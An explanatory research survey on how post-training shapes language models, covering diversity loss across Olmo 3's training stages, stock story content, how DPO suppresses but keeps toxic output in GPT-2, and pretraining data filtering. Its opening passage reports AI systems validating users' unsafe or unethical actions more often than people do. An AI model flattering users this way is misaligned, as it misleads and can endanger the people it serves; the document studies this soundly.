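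The results weaken the usual claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, but they don't rule out human preferences as a cause. People may well prefer agreeable replies when they write or select examples for SFT, and many of the examples now come from models that earlier raters helped to train. But ordinary human politeness can't explain all of the sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study in which AI systems validated users' actions more often than people did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical.

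The GPT-4o update also differed because it used the public's ratings of replies to their own messages. People presumably have more reason to reward agreement when the opinion is theirs. The preference data for the three open models came from other sources, so the small effect of preference training on them doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

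## Olmo 3: where variety is lost between the base model and the finished one

Tülu 3 lost most of the variety in its poems during SFT, but that result covers only one model and one task. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a much wider test because the institute published the training data and a checkpoint, or copy of the model, from after each stage. Researchers who first noticed the problem in 2022 blamed the wrong stage, and they had no such record of OpenAI's models.

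### The first reports of mode collapse

In November 2022, a researcher who writes as janus published a post about text-davinci-002, one of the InstructGPT models that OpenAI offered to customers. When asked for a random number, or for anything else with many reasonable answers, the model strongly favoured a few of them, while the base model spread its answers more widely. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) is a copy of that post, whose original title ended with "due to RLHF".

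OpenAI hadn't used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus apologised for spreading the mistake, which janus had discussed for months with dozens of people who didn't object. Readers then found OpenAI's description of the actual method, which was SFT on human-written replies and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Human ratings still influenced the model, but only by selecting examples for it to imitate, as in rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and some cases where RLHF models gave more varied output than base models.

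RLHF could still have contributed indirectly. Jan Leike of OpenAI told one reader that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models, with very few, if any, from base models. If RLHF had already narrowed the output of some of those models, SFT would have reproduced that narrowness. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this without the data.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared the two methods directly in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). Skobelev, Fithian and Han summarise its diversity results in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). On a summarising task, RLHF made replies more alike, both to the same prompt and across different prompts. On instruction-following, it made no meaningful difference.

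Later studies disagreed about which training stage reduces diversity most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites one in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, the reverse of what happened to Tülu 3's poems. These results can all be correct if the loss depends on the training data as well as the method.

### Three lines of training from one base model

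Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this idea on 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters. Apart from the base model, they belong to three lines:

- Think reasons in writing before it answers. Its SFT used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards followed.
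- Instruct answers directly. It went through the same three stages, but its 2.2 million SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including three versions of GPT.
- RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO. Its six checkpoints come from reinforcement learning applied straight to the base model, with different rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions and general tasks.

Each model wrote 16 replies to every prompt in 15 tasks, most of which had about 500 prompts. The tasks included summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions on contested topics. The researchers removed the written reasoning from Think's replies.

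To measure how much the replies differed in meaning, they used a separate model that turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. If $e_i$ is the vector for reply $i$, the diversity of 16 replies is

$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{120}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j),$$

where 120 is the number of pairs. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, so $D$ is 0 if all the replies mean the same thing and close to 1 if they have little in common.

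The result depends heavily on how variety is measured. On the story task, $D$ fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for Think, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Think used a wider range of phrases to tell stories that were more alike, so a count of different words would not have shown the loss of variety.

### The stage at which each line lost variety

The table shows the change in $D$ at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity on the same task. PRISM contains questions about contested topics, WildBench contains difficult requests from real users, XSum contains news articles to summarise, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

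| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 |
| Stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| PRISM | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 |
| WildBench | −52 | −2 | +6 | −61 | −2 | −1 |
| XSum | −80 | −6 | +6 | −37 | −44 | 0 |
| GSM8K | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 |

Think ended with 38% of the base model's diversity and Instruct with 34%. On average, nearly all of Think's loss occurred during SFT, while a good part of Instruct's occurred during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO reduced Think's diversity only slightly because little of it remained after SFT.

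The rows for stories, PRISM and WildBench are more relevant to conventional output than the averages, because these tasks require a model to choose what to say and how to say it. On these tasks, Instruct also lost most of its variety during SFT. DPO reduced variety most on summaries, some of the mathematics, and questions about what a piece of code would output.

Instruct's 38% loss of diversity is the net result of two rounds of SFT, because its own SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. On average, diversity fell to 38% of the base level after the first round, then rose to 62% after training on Instruct's broader examples. This is good evidence that the examples matter, but retraining a collapsed model may differ from training the base model on the same examples, which nobody did here. The data also changed along with each line's purpose, so the comparison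 can't isolate the number of sources as the cause.

RL-Zero retained 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but this doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless, because these models also changed much less in other ways. A language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with 97% for both Think and Instruct. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models' first answers were right 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. None of the rewards concerned story quality, so there was little reason for the stories to become better or more alike. A reward model trained on people's preferences in stories might have had quite a different effect.

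Reinforcement learning could also narrow a model sharply when its reward did apply to the task. On GSM8K, it reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's level. In the study, only SFT and DPO removed more in a single stage, and only on certain tasks. This fits the earlier finding that rewarding right answers can favour whichever right answer is already common.

### Turning off the written reasoning

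The researchers tested whether Think's answers were alike because it reasoned its way to the same conclusion each time. They made the Think models skip the reasoning and answer at once, and report that this restored no diversity. They conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights and that changes at the time of use can't fix it.

The paper's own scores support this for most tasks but not for summaries. When the finished Think model summarized a set of Reddit posts without reasoning, its diversity score rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On two sets of news articles, the score roughly doubled. The summaries also got much worse, so a large part of the recovered variety may consist of bad summaries.

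The broader conclusion goes too far in any case, because skipping the reasoning is only one possible change. Verbalized sampling is another, and it restored much of the lost variety in Tülu 3's poems without altering the model's weights.

### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

Losing variety is no bad thing if what disappears is wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore split the loss into two parts on tasks where a program can check the answers. They calculated diversity once for all 16 replies, $D_a$, and once for only the correct ones, $D_c$. The share of the loss that comes from narrowing among correct answers is

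$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{final}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{final}}}.$$

This is close to a direct test for pruning. If training only removed wrong answers, the correct ones would keep their relative odds, so $D_c$ would stay the same and the share would be zero. A fall in $D_c$ means training also changed the relative odds of the correct answers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a base model solves a problem by method A in 30% of attempts and by method B in 20%, and gives each of five wrong answers in 10%. Two replies count as completely different unless they use the same method or give the same wrong answer. The chance that two random replies differ is 0.82, and the chance that two correct ones differ is 0.48. Pruning only the wrong answers would leave A at 60% and B at 40%, so overall diversity would fall to 0.48 while diversity among correct answers stayed the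 same. If training instead left A at 90% and B at 10%, both chances would fall to 0.18. Narrowing among correct answers would then account for 0.30 of the total loss of 0.64, or 47%.

The paper's text reports one figure per task for this share, but applying the formula to the scores in its appendix gives somewhat different results for the finished Think and Instruct models. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit. MBPP and HumanEval are sets of short programming problems.

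| Task | Share stated in the text | Share calculated from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% | 91–95% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval | under 10% | about 10% (Instruct) |

The only large disagreement is on MBPP. The 38% may be a mistake, because 38% is the share that comes from removed errors in the Instruct line. A comparison of the programs' structure also supports the higher figure. Among correct MBPP solutions, the average structural difference fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think and 0.69 for Instruct, on a scale where 1 means two programs share no parts.

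HumanEval provides only weak evidence for pruning, although it looks like the best case. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems (about 23) in 16 attempts, and $D_c$ requires at least two correct solutions to the same problem. The finished models solved nearly all 164. The two values of $D_c$ therefore seem to come from largely different sets of problems, with the base model's limited to the easiest.

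On the other tasks, most of the loss of variety happened among correct answers, which pruning only errors wouldn't cause. A filter could still cause it by also rejecting some correct answers, such as those with clumsy explanations or those followed by irrelevant text, which base models often write. The split can show that training did more than remove wrong answers, but not whether it reweighted the correct ones or rejected some of them for another reason.

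The narrowing makes sampling several answers less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raises the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but raises Think's by only 0.4 percentage points. Think is far more accurate to begin with, but its 16 answers are so similar that the extra ones add almost nothing.

A program can't check whether a condolence is correct, so this method doesn't extend to manners. The closest case is stories, where Think's and Instruct's outputs were 63% less diverse than the base model's. The judge preferred nearly all of their stories, but it's unclear from this whether the missing stories were bad or just unusual.

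These results also come from one family of small models. The researchers sampled with fairly low randomness and excluded the least likely tokens at each step, so they couldn't have told a very rare reply from one the model could no longer produce. They didn't measure how varied the reasoning was, and identical answers could have come from different arguments.

### How fine-tuning copies the variety of its examples

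If the examples matter as much as the Olmo results suggest, SFT should be able to increase variety as well as reduce it. Skobelev and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. They measure sameness by the collision probability, the chance that two independent replies to one prompt are identical:

$$C(p) = \sum_y p(y)^2.$$

Let $p$ now be the distribution that the training examples come from and $q$ the model's own distribution. They prove that

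$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)},$$

where the right-hand side is the square root of the KL divergence of the examples' distribution from the model's. The proof is short. A collision is an event involving a pair of replies, so its probability can't differ between $p$ and $q$ by more than the largest difference for any event of that kind. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits that difference to the square root of half the KL divergence between the distributions of pairs, which is twice the divergence for single replies.

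SFT reduces this divergence, so a model that closely fits the distribution of its examples repeats itself about as often as their source does. With too few examples, the model can be too repetitive or too varied.

Both errors occurred in their experiments with four small instruction-tuned models. On questions from three large social surveys, three of the models were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely as the human respondents to repeat an answer. After enough fine-tuning on people's answers, all four were close to the human level. On programming problems, the researchers compared the structure of the programs instead of requiring identical text. The models started at 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level of repetition, and those above and below it both moved closer to it.

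The same result explains how SFT can cause a collapse in variety even when nothing is wrong with the method. The Think model learned from two models that had already been through post-training, and in learning to write like them it adopted their narrower range. Training on condolences written by a thousand different people would presumably have had a different effect from training on a thousand written by one chatbot.

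### Elias and the lighthouse

But imitation doesn't explain everything. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026), four models from different developers, including an Olmo model, wrote 20,000 stories in response to bare requests such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. About half contained "lighthouse", and more than a quarter contained the name "Elias".

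Because Olmo 3's training data is public, Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source of the 11 words. They found 78,958 stories in the post-training data, many of them fan fiction or adult material, and only 3.8% contained any of the words. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, 53 times per million in the post-training stories, and 4 times per million in the fiction used for pretraining. The share of stories containing any of the 11 words was higher in the later stages of post-training, at 8.0% for DPO and 10.9% for reinforcement learning.

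Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training taught the models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which left these harmless stories as the safe choice. This is a pruning explanation, and it is probably incomplete. Strict pruning would have to remove about 99.5% of all other stories to raise the share of these from 3.8% to 88.3%. Fan fiction and adult stories are common in the data, but they surely don't make up that much of the rest.

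The comparison isn't quite fair, though. Many of the training stories answer detailed requests, and a request for fan fiction is unlikely to produce a story about a lighthouse keeper. Among training stories written for a bare "Write a story", the stock words could be much more frequent than 3.8%. The 88.3% also combines four models, three of which have private training data. To test the third mark of pruning, someone would need to give Olmo's base model the same bare requests and count the stock words.

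Pruning a model's most common choices afterwards doesn't restore variety either. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested ways to stop 20 models from reusing names such as Elara and Elias. Given a list of banned names, the models repeated other names instead and used fewer real ones. Keeping a running count of the names already used, and using it to choose among several suggestions, reduced the chance that two characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%.

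### Training with annotations

Most developers want the better answers that SFT brings without the narrower choice of subjects. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tried to get one without the other. They first measured the problem by having Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of various sizes write stories, then comparing features such as the setting, genre and main character's name. Variety rose with model size among base models but fell with size among post-trained ones. In the researchers' own training runs, models that fit the fine-tuning data more closely produced less varied output, and adding examples reduced variety further. This agrees with Skobelev and colleagues' result if the examples cover a narrow range of subjects.

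Their solution is to treat a reply as the result of two choices, what to write about and how to write it. If $z$ is a short description of the content, the probability of reply $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\,Q(y \mid x, z).$$

Ordinary SFT changes both $R$, the choice of content, and $Q$, the way the model writes about it. Springer and colleagues wanted to change only $Q$. During pretraining, they put a description before each document, covering details such as its topic, the people in it and what happens. During SFT, each example also included a description of its reply, but they trained the model to predict only the reply. The finished model first writes a description, drawing on the range it learned in pretraining, and then writes a reply to match.

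On the story test, this closed about 85% of the gap in diversity between a 2.5-billion-parameter model after ordinary SFT and its base model. The method has to begin in pretraining, so a developer can't apply it to an existing model. It also preserves the base model's full range of content, including subjects a developer might prefer to remove. Varied wording would be welcome in a condolence to a bereaved user, but a model with that full range of content might respond with a joke.

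## Toxic text: suppressed by fine-tuning or left out of the training data

A model that no longer makes crude jokes may still be able to make them. The first mark of pruning is that rejected outputs are gone, and sampling alone can't show whether they are. Some researchers have looked inside fine-tuned models for the parts that used to produce toxic text. Others have tried to stop a model from learning such text at all by removing it from the training data.

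### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced what DPO changed in GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model that is tiny by current standards. As GPT-2 reads a text, it keeps a vector for each token, and every layer adds something to that vector. Part of each layer is a block of 4,096 units. If $x$ is the current vector, the block adds

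$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(x \cdot k_i).$$

Each unit has a key $k_i$, which determines how active the unit is, and a value $v_i$, which the unit adds when active. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into numbers close to zero. The model scores each possible next token by comparing the final vector with the token's own vector. A value that points towards the vectors of swearwords therefore makes those words more likely whenever its unit is active.

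To find such values, the researchers trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments that people had labelled toxic or not. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The probe is a direction, and the researchers kept the 128 values that pointed most nearly the same way. Some made swearwords more likely, while another did the same for "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting one of these values at the last layer lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, which is good evidence that the values affect the output.

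Lee and colleagues then trained the model by DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation normally and the rejected one while the probe steered it towards toxic text. After about 6,000 pairs, the toxicity score had fallen to 0.208.

Training had hardly changed the weights, including the toxic values and their keys, which were practically the same as before. But it had changed the vector $x$ that reached them. As an invented example, suppose $x \cdot k$ is 2 for some toxic unit before training, which gives an activation of about 2. If training shifts $x$ so that $x \cdot k$ becomes −0.1, the activation falls to about −0.05, and the unit adds almost nothing even though its key and value are intact. In GPT-2, this shift came from tiny changes to many units in earlier layers, which together moved $x$ away from the toxic keys.

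Toxic words also remained among the model's most likely next words after DPO. The paper lists the top five for three openings where GPT-2 had ranked the same swearword first. The trained model ranked that word third for two of the openings and fourth for the other. DPO also changed the order of two harmless words after "she's full of", where GPT-2 had ranked "something" above "surprises" and the trained model ranked "surprises" higher. Strict pruning would have kept their order. These are three chosen examples, so they can't show how typical this is.

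A more serious weakness is that the same probe helped to produce the rejected texts and to pick out the toxic units, so it isn't surprising that training made those units less active. Nobody rated the continuations, so the study is evidence about DPO as an algorithm. Human comparisons might have changed the model in other ways.

### Later studies of larger models

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested the explanation on GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, and calls it incomplete. Lower activity in toxic units could account for the whole reduction in toxicity only if toxicity depended on a few units, and the paper argues that it does not.

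*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) also found that DPO's changes are small and spread across many tokens and layers. Its proposed method is meant to erase the model's internal representation of toxic text, and the changes it made were mostly in the deeper layers and almost entirely on the toxic tokens. This method is closer to pruning than DPO is, though it is hard to prove that a network no longer represents something. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that DPO makes toxic features harder to detect in early layers and shifts them to later ones, which would mean they were still in the model.

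The details of Lee and colleagues' account have therefore held up less well than its main conclusion, that DPO bypasses the ability to write toxic text without removing it. Behaviour that fine-tuning has suppressed can also return after further training, which would be surprising if the model had lost the ability.

### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

If training leaves most of a network unchanged, much of what the network learned earlier is presumably still there. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, in which it includes DPO. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for SFT.

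The changed weights were in nearly every layer. When the researchers repeated the training but allowed only those weights to change, they got almost the same model. Long training didn't necessarily change many more weights. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, kept 86% of its base model's weights.

The share of weights that fine-tuning changes seems to depend mainly on how familiar the training text is to the model. SFT on a model's own selected answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. The KL penalty made little difference, with 69.8% unchanged in a run with it and 68.8% in a run without it. Lee and colleagues had guessed that the KL penalty was why the changes in GPT-2 were so small. The new result counts against that guess, although it measures how many weights changed, not how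 much each one changed.

This sparsity fits the idea that reinforcement learning suppresses behaviour, but doesn't prove it. Changing very few weights could disable an ability completely if everything the ability contributes has to pass through them. The count also depends on what qualifies as a change, and Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001. Lee and colleagues report smaller average differences for GPT-2, so most of its weights would apparently count as unchanged, even though its toxicity score fell by more than half.

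Nor does a sparse update delete anything from the network, since most weights simply keep their old values.

### Filtering or labelling text during pretraining

If a model never learns to write toxic text, developers don't have to suppress it later. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared several ways to keep models from learning it. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to reduce three kinds of unwanted output: toxic text, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. Automatic tools scored the text, although the paper's title refers to human preferences.

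In one method, filtering, the researchers dropped every document whose average score was too low and repeated the remaining ones to keep the amount of training the same. Filtering is imprecise because a long document can contain an insult and still have a good average, and dropping a document for its insults also removes its harmless sentences.

Another method, conditional training, kept all the text but put a "good" or "bad" label before each sentence or line of code. The finished model starts writing from the "good" label, so its output should follow the training data without the "bad" text. Like a ban on curses, this amounts to strict pruning of the model's usual output, and a model that learned it perfectly would never make the crude joke after a "good" label. But it would still know crude jokes, because it would also have learned what follows a "bad" label.

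Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of text written without a prompt from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering was the best method for code style and did well on the other tasks, but it damaged general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks. The researchers estimated general ability by how closely a model's predictions matched those of GPT-3. Conditional training even slightly improved the models' accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage, but it did worse than ordinary pretraining at solving programming problems.

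They also tried penalising the tokens of unwanted sentences. The resulting model was the hardest to provoke into toxic replies, but its accuracy on the last-word test was very low, which further suggests that penalties also affect text nobody objected to.

Training on labelled text throughout pretraining worked better than starting halfway through, with scores for personal information of 0.0013 and 0.0018 respectively, where lower is better. However, none of the methods made unwanted output impossible. When another model searched for prompts that would provoke such output, every model's scores kept getting worse over ten rounds, even for models trained on filtered data. A filter misses some bad text, and a model can combine what remains in ways that no document did.

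### Removing knowledge and removing manners

Filtering has worked better for facts. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after removing text about biology that someone could misuse. The stronger of their two filters removed 8% to 9% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and slightly more in the final phase. On a test that didn't let them compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance on the removed subject. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated knowledge.

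The filtered models also learned little about the subject from up to 300 million tokens of further training on it, more than ten times the amount that post-training safeguards could withstand. Filtering therefore comes closer to the first mark of pruning than fine-tuning has. The match is incomplete because the models could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt.

Filtering the training data has been less successful with toxic text than with precise facts. O'Brien and colleagues point to two studies in which safety training sometimes worked less well on models that had learned from filtered data. They speculate that this is because a precise fact comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't require precise knowledge. This is plausible. A model trained without insults has still learned the words "your", "cooking" and "dreadful" and how to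 put them together, but it can't produce the result of a laboratory experiment in the same way.

By this reasoning, filtering training data should be a poor way to teach a model manners, because an inappropriate reply to a bereaved user may contain nothing that a filter would catch. A joke that would be fine at a birthday party is cruel here only because it answers a message about a death. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities, but it also notes that whether a text is harmful depends on its context.

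Even human judges can disagree about what to remove. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, the audit of filters mentioned earlier, annotators read sentences and considered the harm of keeping or removing them. The pretraining filters had let through an advertisement for cannabis sweets, which an annotator saw as a possible invitation to take the drug. In another case, an annotator objected that removal would deprive people with a medical condition of health information.

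### How toxic training text can help

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, one of the two studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to the training data on purpose. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its unrestrained discussions. They measured the toxicity of each model's output before and after post-training.

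The first two rows of the table use sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues collected, and the last two use ToxiGen, a set of texts about minorities and other groups. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means more toxic.

| Test | 4chan text in pretraining | Base model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence openings | None | 31.2 | 28.0 | 29.7 |
| Sentence openings | 10% | 46.1 | 25.8 | 13.0 |
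| ToxiGen | None | 41.4 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| ToxiGen | 10% | 49.5 | 37.6 | 27.5 |

Adding 4chan text made the base model more toxic. After DPO, however, the model trained on 4chan text was much less toxic than the one trained without it. DPO barely improved the clean model, which had started with a lower toxicity score. SFT showed the same pattern, but with much smaller differences. The benefit levelled off at around 10% to 15% 4chan text and had begun to shrink at 20%.

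Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. A network has to represent more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. They measure the overlap for feature $i$ as

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the one for, say, medical language, then moving the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from medical language. In a toy network with twelve features and only four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data overlapped more with the others, and the overlap fell as the researchers added examples of it. A model that has seen very little toxic text may therefore have no clean direction for post-training to push against.

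The evidence from Olmo-1B itself is consistent with this but modest. Probes for toxicity were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. The models also became steadily better at recognising toxic text as pretraining included more of it. The paper cites an earlier study in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering most kinds of questions.

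These are very small models, with two training runs for each mixture, so 10% may not be the right amount for a larger one. The results also don't show that the clean model's poor recognition of toxicity made DPO less effective. But they suggest that removing toxic text also removes some of what a model needs to tell an appropriate reply from an inappropriate one. Fine-tuning leaves that knowledge in place, but it also leaves the model able to write toxic replies.

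Labelling and rewriting toxic text are both ways to keep the knowledge while discouraging the behaviour. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes a 2025 study that used synthetic data to make pretraining examples safer while keeping as much of their information as possible. In the 2026 paper's own experiments, models behaved better in ordinary use when such measures began at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

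The case for removal is stronger for dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) considers filtering the safer choice while post-training safeguards remain unreliable, and treats filtering to change a model's character as a separate problem. Developers can also combine filtering with fine-tuning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and sensitive personal data out of the pretraining text, then using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of the model on safety. The developers used that copy as one of two teachers for the final model, so Beam learned its principles of behaviour from examples and rewards.
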